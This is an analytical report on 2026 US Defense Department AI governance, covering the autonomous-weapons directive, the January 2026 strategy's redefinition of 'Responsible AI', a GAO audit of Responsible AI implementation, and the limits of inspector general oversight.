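No replacement was publicly known by early December 2026. Reporters would probably have noticed one. DoD announced the 2023 version and briefed the press the day it was released, and it must now notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days. Vincent's December 2 article, which covers DoD's plans for autonomous warfare in some detail, does not mention a new directive. But DoD has become less open about autonomous weapons and could have issued a replacement without announcing it.

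Most likely, the January 2023 directive remains in force and DoD is about three months late with the update. Despite the delay, the old rules apply until DoD changes or cancels them. A new version would probably name the text it replaces on its first page, as the 2023 version does under "Reissues and Cancels". Until one appears, observers can accurately say that the 2023 text was in force on August 13 and that no successor was public by early December. Saying that the Trump administration has left the directive alone would go too far, given the order to revise it and the new waiver board.

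These checks can show what DoD requires, but not whether program offices comply. The entry for Directive 3000.09 would look the same whether officials had carried out 20 senior reviews since 2023 or none.

NSPM-11 gives only a rough idea of what the update might change. The new text must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy of speeding up adoption and eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also calls for testing, for reliable and controllable AI, and for commanders to remain accountable. The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central standard of the current directive, so DoD could keep that phrase or drop it. Replacing it with "controllability" would probably weaken the rule. The White House defines that term as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator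 might meet this standard by reviewing strikes afterward and adjusting the software.

Even a published update might not contain the whole policy, because NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within 90 days. It also directed DoD to align its other relevant policies with the new guidance once that is issued, then review them every year. A reader who checks only Directive 3000.09 could miss changes in the instructions and manuals under it.

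NSPM-11 immediately rescinded National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". President Biden had signed that memorandum in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. NSPM-11 gave officials up to 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, so there may have been a period when neither the old guidance nor its replacement was in force. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing NSPM-11's drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Critics who say the administration has repealed AI safeguards can correctly cite the rescinded presidential memorandum, but its repeal is not evidence that DoD has repealed its directive on weapons.

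### How the January strategy changed "Responsible AI"

The Department of War has kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed its meaning. In the relevant paragraph of its strategy, the department promises to clarify the term and continues, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The paragraph's two main instructions are that the department must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the set of rules an AI company imposes on its customers.

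| Subject | Ethical principles of 2020 | Responsible AI paragraph of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Staff exercise judgment and remain responsible | Not mentioned |
| Bias | DoD takes steps to minimize unintended bias | No ideological tuning |
| Understanding | Staff understand the technology and can audit it | Not mentioned |
| Testing | DoD tests AI for defined uses throughout its life | Benchmarks for "model objectivity" only |
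| Shutting down | People can disengage or deactivate a system | Not mentioned |
| Companies' usage limits | Not mentioned | DoD uses models without limits on lawful military uses |

The two columns have little in common. The old principles mostly cover whether an AI system works as intended and whether people can understand and stop it, while the new paragraph mostly covers which models DoD should buy and on what terms. The new paragraph gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

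That language limits what a company can forbid DoD to do, but it does not release DoD staff from DoD's own rules. Some uses of AI may be lawful and still violate department policy. For example, Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of every non-exempt autonomous weapon, though no known statute does. The contract language removes a safeguard only where a company's usage policy was what prevented a particular use.

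Other parts of the strategy are harder to reconcile with the old principles. It calls for the latest AI models to reach users "within 30 days of public release", which leaves little time for the testing that the principle of reliability requires. It also directs DoD to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". A program manager could satisfy both the principles and the strategy, but it would be harder than before January.

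The strategy did not cancel the 2020 principles, the 2021 tenets or the 2022 plan. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that puts the ethical principles into practice, and treated the strategy as the latest in a series of guidance documents. So DoD has not abolished Responsible AI. It is more accurate to say that DoD has redefined it, although the old and new meanings coexist for now.

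This could change without much notice, because the strategy also directs the CDAO, with no deadline, to make sure that "all existing AI policy guidance" agrees with it. An outsider checking on Responsible AI should therefore look for revised versions of the 2022 plan and the CDAO's testing guidance, and compare them with copies from before January 2026.

### Weakening a rule through its definitions

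A small change to a definition can exempt weapons from a rule that is still in force. A drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model currently counts as autonomous. If DoD widened the term "specific target group" to include all tanks of one model within an area chosen by the operator, the drone would count as semi-autonomous, and its developers would no longer need a senior review. The text of the review requirement would be unchanged, and DoD could truthfully say that it was still in force.

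The current definitions already leave some room for this. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review if DoD does not *intend* it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone whose software could choose its own targets might therefore be exempt if the program's documents describe only attacks on targets chosen by an operator. The directive narrows this gap by forbidding commanders to use or modify such a weapon outside the exempt classes without approval. Even so, an outsider cannot tell from a drone's capabilities alone whether it needed a review.

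Directive 3000.09 relies on other documents for some important definitions. The Department of Defense takes the meanings of "weapon system" and "materiel" from a separate dictionary of military terms, and the meaning of "robust AI" from the 2022 Responsible AI plan. The definition of "weapon system" helps decide which systems the directive covers, and several exemptions apply only to weapons that fire at materiel. A change to either dictionary definition could change which weapons the directive covers or exempts, even though the directive would still be dated January 2023.

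The ethical principles are better protected than the 2022 plan. The directive reproduces all five principles in full, so they would remain in its weapons policy even if DoD cancelled the 2020 memorandum. But it mostly refers to the plan only by name. If the CDAO rewrote the plan to match the January strategy, officials conducting a senior review might check weapons against a weaker document.

A change in definition can also make a rule stronger. CSIS wants the update to Directive 3000.09 to define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. Targeting software with that ability would then need a senior review, even if DoD didn't change the review procedure.

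## What the GAO's 2026 audit of Responsible AI shows

Readers of DoD's published rules learn little about whether anyone carries them out. The fullest public evidence on this is GAO-27-107837, a report GAO published on October 14, 2026. It covers Responsible AI, meaning the principles, tenets and 2022 plan that apply to all of DoD's AI. Its main findings do not concern Directive 3000.09 or the senior review of autonomous weapons, so the audit is poor evidence for claims about either.

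### How GAO did the audit

A 2024 Senate report on the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2025 asked GAO to review how DoD was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO worked on the audit from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The audit therefore began under President Biden, and the request for it cannot have been a reaction to anything the current administration did.

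GAO drew on interviews with officials, CDAO records and a survey of 10 DoD components. Bot Mutiny lists them as the five military services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force), two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency). Each component answered for one AI use case. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also mentions tools for processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, so the 10 cases include both weapons and other uses.

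The survey respondents were involved in building the systems they were assessing, so their admissions of problems are more believable than their reassurances. But some also told GAO that more access to experts would help them use AI more responsibly, and officials who want more help have a reason to emphasize gaps. GAO can request records to check such answers, although the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) found that GAO and DoD still needed to agree on how to handle requests for highly sensitive information.

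### The findings and their dates

Although the report is from October 2026, some of what it describes happened more than a year earlier.

| Finding | Date | Basis | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Responsible AI Working Council did not meet | Late 2024 to August 2025 | CDAO officials | Capacity |
| 4 of 10 respondents reported no requirements aligned with the tenets | June 12 to August 14, 2025 | Survey | Procedure |
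| 3 of 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs | June 12 to August 14, 2025 | Survey | Procedure |
| 9 of 10 components had established oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | June 12 to August 14, 2025 | Survey | Policy and capacity |
| DoD moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | August 2025 | DoD guidance | Capacity |
| The CDAO had filled 3 of 10 authorized Responsible AI posts | February 2026 | CDAO officials | Capacity |
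| 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were incomplete | April 2026 | CDAO records | Capacity |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates. The survey closed on the day Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved the CDAO, and almost five months before Hegseth issued the January 2026 AI strategy, so the answers cannot show how either decision affected the 10 projects. The answers were 14 months old when GAO published them. GAO's summaries of the individual cases are more recent, with information up to March 2026.

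None of the findings concerns results in the field. The closest is that six of the 10 respondents had identified risks in using their system in real operations. This is hard to interpret because finding risks is part of a team's job, and the four teams that reported none may have had safer systems or may not have looked.

### The council, the staff and the plan

The Responsible AI Working Council has been DoD's permanent forum for staff-level work on Responsible AI since May 2021. CDAO officials told GAO that the council stopped meeting because of other priorities. Oliverio reports that these priorities, which included guidance on generative AI and a contribution to government-wide work on AI risk, kept the Responsible AI Division from organizing meetings. The council may therefore have stopped meeting partly because the division has a small staff, in which case the lapse and the small staff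 are not independent signs of decline.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". According to Bot Mutiny, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own oversight system. This is evidence that the lapse led to slower or duplicated work. GAO calls the council a "collaborative forum" for discussing and resolving issues, although NPR makes it sound like a regulator by calling it "the office charged with overseeing AI regulation". Nothing in GAO's description suggests that a system needed the council's approval, so the months without meetings do not mean that any system skipped a required check.

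The council still has no charter setting out its roles, responsibilities or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that the council "is at risk of lapsing again". The missing charter also makes the council harder for outsiders to monitor, because without a set schedule they can't tell whether it has missed a meeting.

The figure of 10 authorized posts comes from a 2023 memo on resources, which included a post for an AI ethicist. With three posts filled and at least 378 use cases across DoD, the division had at least 126 use cases per person. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that this was "a very small number of folks" for such a large responsibility. The ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the 2022 plan leaves most of the work to the components. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks DoD completed under the plan was for components to designate or hire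 their own Responsible AI leads, who are not among the three.

If 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete, 35 were complete, or 55%. That percentage gives the same weight to naming a Responsible AI lead as to building a tool that detects when a model has stopped working properly. It could also rise without anyone finishing another task, because DoD might drop some of the old tasks when it brings existing guidance into line with the January strategy. If it dropped 14 of the 29 unfinished tasks, the completion rate would rise to 35 of 50, or 70%. A future rate is comparable with the April 2026 figure only if the total is still 64.

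Some of the gaps that components reported would remain even if the CDAO filled all 10 posts and the council met every week. Bot Mutiny describes a Marine Corps response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force response said that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data, algorithms or characteristics. This lack of insight conflicts with the principle of traceability because staff can't audit information that contractors withhold. Fixing this would probably require different contract terms.

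### What the survey answers mean

In military purchasing, a requirement is a formal statement of what a system must be able to do. One of the six tenets calls for building Responsible AI into requirements, so the four projects without any aligned requirements did not meet it. Their requirements may still have been sound. For example, a program might require software to recognize tanks reliably in fog without connecting that requirement to the tenets, and its official could then truthfully answer that no requirement was aligned with them.

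The audit also does not show that the projects broke a binding rule. Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction", and that some of the projects were at an early stage. Most of the 10 projects had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. The rules would be stricter for any of the four that was an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, because Directive 3000.09 makes the principles and the 2022 plan binding for those weapons.

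Seven respondents expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, three didn't know, and none said there would be no monitoring. Not knowing is reasonable for a prototype but worrying for a system about to enter service, so readers would need to know how close each project was to deployment to judge those three answers.

The answers on oversight bodies are more reassuring. Nine components had established such bodies "in guidance" or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. At least two components therefore had a body, or plans for one, but had taken no steps to set up its activities. A body established in guidance may also not be active, since the council itself existed on paper for months without meeting.

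### Why 4 of 10 does not mean 40 percent

The 10 cases were 2.6% of the 378 that DoD had reported by February 2026. EconoTimes reports that CDAO officials told GAO the real total was likely higher, so the true share is probably lower. Bot Mutiny notes that GAO called the survey "nongeneralizable", meaning that its results should not be generalized to the rest of the department.

Even a random sample of 10 would leave a great deal of uncertainty. Suppose that GAO had drawn its cases at random and that a share *p* of all DoD use cases had no aligned requirements. The probability of finding exactly *k* such cases in the sample would be very close to

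C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 10. If *p* were 12%, the chance of finding four or more would be only about 2.5%. If *p* were 74%, the chance of finding four or fewer would also be about 2.5%. Shares below 12% or above 74% would make the result even more surprising, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. The same method gives similarly wide ranges for the other questions about use cases.

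| Answer | In the sample | 95% range if the sample had been random |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| Did not know whether outputs would have continuous monitoring | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The real uncertainty is greater, because the sample was not random. Each component supplied one case, however many it had. For example, one component might have 100 use cases, 90 of them with aligned requirements, while another has five, none of them aligned. The average of the two components' rates would be 45%, but 90 of their 105 use cases, or 86%, would have aligned requirements. A component may also prefer to show auditors a project that is going well, which would make the results too favorable.

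Without any assumption about how the cases were chosen, the survey gives almost no information about the department as a whole. At least four of the 378 reported cases (1%) had no aligned requirements. If the other six did have some, at most 372 (98%) had none.

The survey is much better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. NPR's headline, that the guidelines "aren't always followed", is accurate if even one project did not follow them, and GAO found four. The survey provides no basis for saying that 40% of Pentagon AI projects ignore the guidelines.

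The finding on oversight bodies is also stronger than the sample size suggests, because it is about components, and DoD has far fewer components than use cases. The survey included all five military services in DoD, and only one of the 10 components surveyed had not begun to establish an oversight body. If their answers were accurate, at least four of the five services had begun to establish one by August 2025.

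### How much of this began in 2025

The audit gives some support to the view that the Trump administration weakened Responsible AI, though less than the figures seem to give at first.

Both administrations share responsibility for the gap in the council's meetings, which officials blamed on workload. The council resumed meeting under the current administration, which counts against the idea that the new leadership wanted to abolish it. GAO's audit was under way throughout, so its questions may have helped revive the meetings, but there is no direct evidence of this.

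GAO reports only one staff count, so its audit cannot show how the vacancies arose, but it helps explain why they persist. CDAO officials told GAO that the office is "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructures after its move under the Under Secretary, a move the current administration ordered. Critics can therefore fairly say that DoD under Hegseth is leaving the posts empty, but they would need other evidence to show that it caused the vacancies.

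However, GAO points out that DoD has repeatedly restructured the offices responsible for AI since 2018. This administration is responsible only for the latest move, in 2025, and the delays it caused.

For the 2022 plan, the missing baseline is the number of tasks that DoD had completed by January 2025. DoD issued the plan in June 2022 and had completed 35 tasks by April 2026, 46 months later. At a constant pace, it would have completed about 24 by January 2025, after 31 months. If the true number was 33, work almost stopped after the change of administration, whereas 15 would mean that work sped up. Some slowing would be normal anyway, because organizations tend to finish the easy tasks first.

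The survey has no earlier round to compare with, but GAO conducted it before the January strategy, so it may be most useful as a baseline for judging later change. If GAO asked the same 10 components the same questions again, outsiders would have their first direct comparison of such projects before and after the strategy.

### What DoD agreed to do

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, for example in a charter, and "take action to address Responsible AI workforce needs". DoD agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that DoD had carried out neither by October 22, but that was only eight days after the report came out, so it is weak evidence of DoD's intentions. NPR also asked DoD when it planned to act and received no answer.

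Because the staffing recommendation does not specify filling the 10 posts, DoD could try to satisfy it by borrowing people from other offices, moving work to the components, or perhaps reducing what it expects the division to achieve. DoD can therefore agree to address its workforce needs even though CDAO officials expect no new hiring.

DoD may not make either recommendation a priority. In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". ("Staffing" is Pentagon jargon for circulating a document for comment.) A charter for a working council seems to be the kind of process he meant. However, GAO and DoD's own 2022 plan both argue that Responsible AI helps DoD move faster, because troops adopt tools they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that Responsible AI "should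 be considered the same as operationally effective AI". If Hegseth's officials accept that argument, they have a reason to support the division even under a strategy built around speed.

DoD's agreement is weak evidence that it will act soon. DoD also agreed to all seven recommendations in a March 2022 GAO report on AI strategy. One, to define who does what when DoD organizations collaborate on AI, was still open in August 2026. DoD had issued the CDAO's charter in November 2024 but not a companion directive on the components' roles. Then the August 2025 reorganization required it to revise the charter as well. DoD now expects to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

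### What a "closed" recommendation means

GAO tracks the status of its recommendations on a public page for each report. It lists each recommendation as open, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. GAO closes one as implemented when it decides that the agency's actions meet the recommendation's intent. The actions required therefore depend on what GAO asked for, which in 2022 was mostly documents.

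| What GAO recommended in 2022 | What DoD did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Make future AI strategies comprehensive | Issued a new strategy in November 2023 | Implemented |
| Set procedures for reviewing the strategy | Issued guidance in March 2024 describing an annual review | Implemented |
| Write a roadmap for the inventory of AI activities | Gave the White House budget office a plan that included one | Implemented |
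| Issue guidance with outcomes and performance indicators | Listed outcomes in the 2023 strategy and described a process for measuring performance in 2024 | Implemented |
| Write a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI | Wrote one, then dropped the platform in favor of alternatives | Implemented |
| Establish common AI terminology | Issued a memo on terminology in September 2023 | Implemented |
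| Define roles for collaborating on AI | Issued the CDAO's charter, but not the companion directive | Open |

GAO reasonably marked recommendations "implemented" because it had asked for guidance and roadmaps, and DoD mostly produced them. That status does not show that the activities described in the documents took place. For example, the 2023 strategy stated that performance indicators "will be established, refined, and monitored". GAO closed the recommendation based on that strategy and the guidance that followed, but the closure does not show that anyone has since measured performance.

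DoD also carried out GAO's recommendation on its AI inventory without yet having the full count that outsiders would want. In 2022, GAO found that the inventory was incomplete and left out classified activities. It later closed the recommendation because DoD had produced a roadmap for the inventory. In February 2026, CDAO officials still thought their count of 378 use cases was probably too low.

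The closure of a recommendation can also go out of date. GAO's first recommendation in 2022 concerned "future AI strategies", and GAO closed it because the 2023 strategy satisfied it. That closure is not evidence that Hegseth's January 2026 strategy meets the same standard.

The recommendation about the council will probably be the easier of the two from 2026 to close. DoD could issue a charter of a few pages, and GAO might then mark the recommendation as implemented even if the council didn't meet as planned. To check whether the council is working, an outsider could ask for the dates of its meetings. For the staffing recommendation, they could ask for a new count of filled posts and a list of what the division is still responsible for.

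GAO (2009) used the label "closed–not implemented" both when DoD did not intend to act on a recommendation and when changed circumstances meant it no longer applied. If DoD abolished the Responsible AI Division, GAO might close the staffing recommendation because there was no longer a division to staff. There would then be one fewer open recommendation even though the safeguard was weaker.

Of the 3,099 recommendations that GAO made to DoD in fiscal years 2001 to 2008, 61% had been closed as implemented by September 2009, 12% had been closed as not implemented and 27% were still open. GAO's count a year earlier showed almost the same proportions, with most recommendations from 2001 implemented and most from 2007 still open. These figures are old and cover subjects as different as spare parts and payroll, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that DoD will more likely than not carry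 out the 2026 recommendations eventually, and that finding them still open in a year would not by itself be a sign of bad faith.

GAO cannot force DoD to act, so it also asked Congress to consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. One problem behind them, which GAO found in 2023, was that DoD had not made anyone responsible for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. According to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*, Congress can respond to such a request by passing a law, or draw attention to it by holding hearings. A law could set a deadline, which the two new recommendations lack.

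## Inspector general reports and the limits of auditors' access

DoD's inspector general does work similar to GAO's from inside the department and, on paper, has a right to any people and records it decides it needs. The office has published a critical evaluation of how DoD governs AI and has classified others. In June 2026, it began checking what DoD had done in response to these evaluations.

### From announcement to closed recommendation

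Most projects first become public when the inspector general announces them in a memo telling the offices concerned what it plans to examine. The plan can change. In June 2026 the DoD Inspector General reannounced an evaluation of counter-drone systems with a new title and objective, seven weeks after the first announcement. In May the office terminated an audit of a submarine overhaul that it had announced in February. In another June notice, the office described the objective only as classified. Because an announcement shows only that auditors intend to examine a subject, it is not evidence that they have found anything wrong.

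Before publishing a report, the office sends a draft to the managers it audited. Their written replies, called management comments, normally appear at the back of the final report. These comments are worth reading because managers have to put their objections on the record there. The final report also gives each recommendation a status.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unresolved | Managers have not agreed to act, or have not proposed anything that would fix the problem |
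| Resolved | Managers have agreed to act or proposed a suitable fix |
| Closed | The inspector general has verified that managers did what they agreed to do |

A "resolved" recommendation stays open until someone verifies the work. "Closed" has a narrower meaning here than at GAO, which closes some recommendations that an agency never carried out.

### The 2024 evaluation of the CDAO

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (DODIG-2025-039, November 14, 2024) is the most useful of these reports for judging claims about erosion. The inspector general set out to assess how well the CDAO developed AI strategy and policy, and how it bought and developed AI products. Partway through, the inspector general dropped the products part and said it would consider evaluating that separately later.

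The evaluators interviewed officials from the CDAO and three other offices and read memos, draft policies and meeting records, finishing in June 2024. They did not test or inspect any AI system.

The auditors found that DoD was far behind on its basic documents. The Deputy Secretary had ordered a charter for the CDAO by June 1, 2022. Two years later, the charter and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policy. The plan for carrying out DoD's November 2023 AI strategy was also a draft. More than 60 directives, memos and other documents still officially belonged to the four organizations that DoD had merged into the CDAO in 2022. The new drafts would have cancelled or absorbed six of those documents.

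The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It replied that in March 2023 it had sent out guidance for carrying out the strategy, and that the guidance needed no formal signature. The year must be a mistake, because the strategy did not exist until that November. The inspector general accepted a final copy of the guidance and closed the recommendation, although it had also asked for definitions of key AI terms, which the CDAO had put off until the instruction came out.

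The other recommendation, to publish the charter and the instruction, stayed open. DoD issued the charter that month. It had probably still not issued the instruction in June 2026, when the inspector general listed this report among those with unfinished recommendations.

As a baseline for comparison, the evaluation mostly helps defenders of the current administration. It describes DoD's AI policy in mid-2024 as late, incomplete and confusing to the people who had to follow it, so nobody can fairly say that DoD dismantled a clear, finished set of policies in 2025. The CDAO also described its Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps teams compare projects with the ethical principles, as "a voluntary process", so a program that ignores it in 2026 does not show that DoD has relaxed a requirement.

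A working group on the AI strategy, with people from 44 DoD organizations, met in March and May 2024. CDAO officials expected it to report to a senior council at the end of that fiscal year and annually afterward. If DoD kept to the schedule, reports should exist for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, with a third due at the end of September 2026. An outsider could test for later decline by checking whether the group produced them. The evaluators did not count the Responsible AI Division's staff or look at weapons reviews, so the evaluators' report provides no baseline for either.

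### The follow-up announced in June 2026

On June 29, 2026, the DoD Inspector General announced the *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The web notice gives no objective beyond the title, but according to the memo, the evaluation is meant to establish the status of open recommendations on AI policy and procedures from five earlier reports. These are the evaluation of the CDAO, a classified 2023 report on intelligence agencies' use of language technology, a classified 2026 report on Maven, and two advisories on quantum technologies.

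The memo went to the Under Secretaries for Research and Engineering and for Personnel and Readiness, the Chief Information Officer, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the auditors general of the military departments. It was not addressed separately to the CDAO, although one of the five reports is entirely about that office. The omission is consistent with the CDAO's move under Research and Engineering in August 2025.

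No results are publicly known, and none appeared among the latest entries on the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluations* page, which ran to August 27. The Maven evaluation took 17 months from announcement to final report, so the delay is not suspicious. When the results come, they should show whether DoD finished things like the missing instruction. They probably won't cover senior reviews of autonomous weapons because, judging by their titles, none of the five reports was about those reviews.

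### Redacted and classified reports

Some inspector general reports have passages blacked out. In a May 2026 report on civilian harm, the DoD Inspector General (2026) explained that the department had marked the missing text as controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it is not secret. The department under examination therefore had a say in what outsiders could read. But a redaction is not evidence of a cover-up, and in many reports some of the redactions hide only email addresses.

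Other reports are entirely classified. The DoD Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2024) announced a study of how effectively that agency had taken on the Maven program. The final report is dated February 10, 2026, and the inspector general lists it with the note "no redacted version is available". A DoD Inspector General entry on a government website for oversight reports shows one open recommendation, whose text is also classified. Outsiders therefore know that the inspector general wanted something changed and had not yet verified the change, but not whether it concerned accuracy, cost or paperwork.

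Auditors can also publish a report and put sensitive details in a classified annex for readers with the right clearance. The public text can then be accurate but omit the most serious examples, so anyone relying on it should check whether an annex exists.

The findings of a classified report sometimes appear in summary elsewhere. The reports that inspectors general send Congress every six months include the outcome of a joint evaluation of AI at the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of DoD that intercepts communications. The DoD Inspector General's *Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration* (2021) shows that the office began the evaluation alone in August 2020, terminated it in July 2021 and restarted it a month later with the NSA's own inspector general. The final report, the DoD Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security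 Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is classified.

The NSA Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) states that evaluators found the NSA had taken steps to bring AI into its operations but needed a better inventory of its AI and clearer requirements for documenting AI tools. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to DoD. A later audit, summarized in the NSA Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), found that the agency's AI governance was "still evolving" and that the agency could strengthen its oversight. The summaries are too short to show whether the NSA had improved between the two reviews.

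### Comparing a plan with what happened

The May 2026 report DOWIG-2026-084 covers civilian harm rather than AI, but claims about AI safeguards need to be checked the same way. In 2022 DoD adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by September 2025. The evaluators asked the responsible organizations what they had done and requested documents to prove it. They rated progress in February 2025 and again in July.

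By February, DoD had hired staff, issued a policy and set up a steering committee and an expert center. That month, two senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing parts of the program. DoD then missed the deadline on all 11 objectives. Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals by April 2026, but by then the committee had stopped meeting, the Army had stopped paying for a database and many of the staff had left. The written policy stayed in force throughout. Some problems predated the proposals, including slow hiring and a committee that took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for each action.

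The drop from "mostly complete" in February to "at risk" by July exaggerates how much finished work DoD lost. An action counted as "mostly complete" if more than half of the organizations responsible for it had finished or were on track to finish, so it could get that rating before any of them had finished. "At risk", the rating for every objective by July, could also mean that the evaluators lacked evidence. The report also gives inconsistent figures for February. The main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete, while an appendix lists six and five.

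The Under Secretary for Policy rejected a recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law. He argued that DoD already complied because it had named the official the law requires and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the official and the center specific duties. The recommendation was left unresolved.

Critics went further than the report did. The inspector general concluded that DoD "may not comply" with its own policy, but Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* presents this as a finding that DoD is violating both the policy and federal law. A former official at the center, quoted by The Intercept (2026), called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

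A similar evaluation of Directive 3000.09 would start from a list of weapons with autonomous functions and check whether each has an approval, a documented exemption or a waiver. Neither GAO nor the inspector general appears to have published such an evaluation.

### When DoD refuses or delays access

Policy officials refused to let the civilian harm evaluators observe a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress on the plan, despite the evaluators' legal right to records. When the Joint Staff later said it had verified the progress that commands reported, the evaluators could not check this in the tool, although a policy official had told them that its data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Inspector General Act also lets the Secretary stop an audit to protect national security, as long as Congress receives notice.

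GAO also has trouble getting some information from DoD. Congress ordered a review of how DoD handles GAO's requests for information, and the DoD Inspector General published it in August 2025 as DODIG-2025-148. GAO said that DoD generally answered on time, except when requests involved highly sensitive material such as war plans. GAO gave five examples of audits with access problems, and the inspector general studied three of them.

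| Subject of GAO's audit | Time to obtain the sensitive records | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | 23 months | Officials took five months to forward a request to the Under Secretary for Policy |
| Law of war policies | 12 months | The policy office took six months to decide on access, against a limit of 21 days |
| New Army and Marine Corps units | 10 months | GAO's contact at DoD spent five months working out how to get approval |

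The inspector general blamed GAO's slow access on confusion more than obstruction. DoD had no written list of the approvals that a sensitive request needed. It had five guidance documents for the officers who deal with GAO, but none of the five officers involved had received all of them, and one had received none. GAO never used its strongest tool, a formal letter from its head that gives the agency's head 20 days to respond. All three audits began in 2022, so the slow access predates the current administration. As of August 2025, the Under Secretary for Policy had not replied to a recommendation to write down the steps.

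Nobody has published how often DoD delays requests for sensitive records. GAO had 741 audits and other reviews involving DoD between October 2021 and August 2024, but its five problem cases can't be used to calculate a rate. They were only examples, one came from before that period, and most of the 741 reviews probably never required war plans. The files from a senior review of an autonomous weapon would probably be similarly sensitive, so auditors might wait a year or more for them.

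DoD can also delay publication because it checks GAO's drafts for sensitive information. Between May and November 2023, these checks took an average of 40 days for 26 drafts, against a 30-day deadline. Two drafts that needed a full security review took an average of 77 days.

### Is the inspector general still independent?

In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who had been DoD's inspector general since December 2022. The White House emailed Storch and other inspectors general, citing only "changing priorities". That September, Hegseth said in a speech that the inspector general process had been "weaponized" and promised to end anonymous complaints. Just Security reports that appointing a successor took nearly a year, and that the successor's actions and earlier ties to the Trump administration have raised doubts about the office's neutrality. The office's new secondary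 title, Department of War Inspector General, does not change its legal powers.

The dismissal gives any successor a reason to worry about displeasing the president, but it does not show that the office's later reports are wrong. Some of those reports have been unwelcome to DoD's leaders. In December 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that Hegseth had sent nonpublic details of air strikes over the messaging app Signal two to four hours before the strikes. The civilian harm report followed in May.

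However, both projects started before the successor arrived. The civilian harm evaluation dates from October 2024, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee requested the Signal investigation in March 2025, as DefenseScoop reported. These projects are good evidence that the staff could finish critical work after the dismissal, but weaker evidence about what the new inspector general will choose to investigate. The AI follow-up is modestly encouraging because the office began it under the new leadership, but it only revisits old recommendations.

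For now, criticism of DoD from this office deserves at least as much trust as before, because its leaders have more to lose by publishing it. A report that finds no problems deserves more checking than it would have in 2024, starting with whether the evaluators saw the original records or relied on what managers told them.

### When there is no report

The absence of a report on a safeguard doesn't show whether the safeguard works. Auditors may never have examined it, or they may have classified their findings, ended the project early or narrowed its scope. For example, the 2024 evaluation found nothing wrong with the CDAO's purchases of AI products only because the evaluators had dropped that question. The omission is not evidence that the purchases were sound or that problems were concealed.

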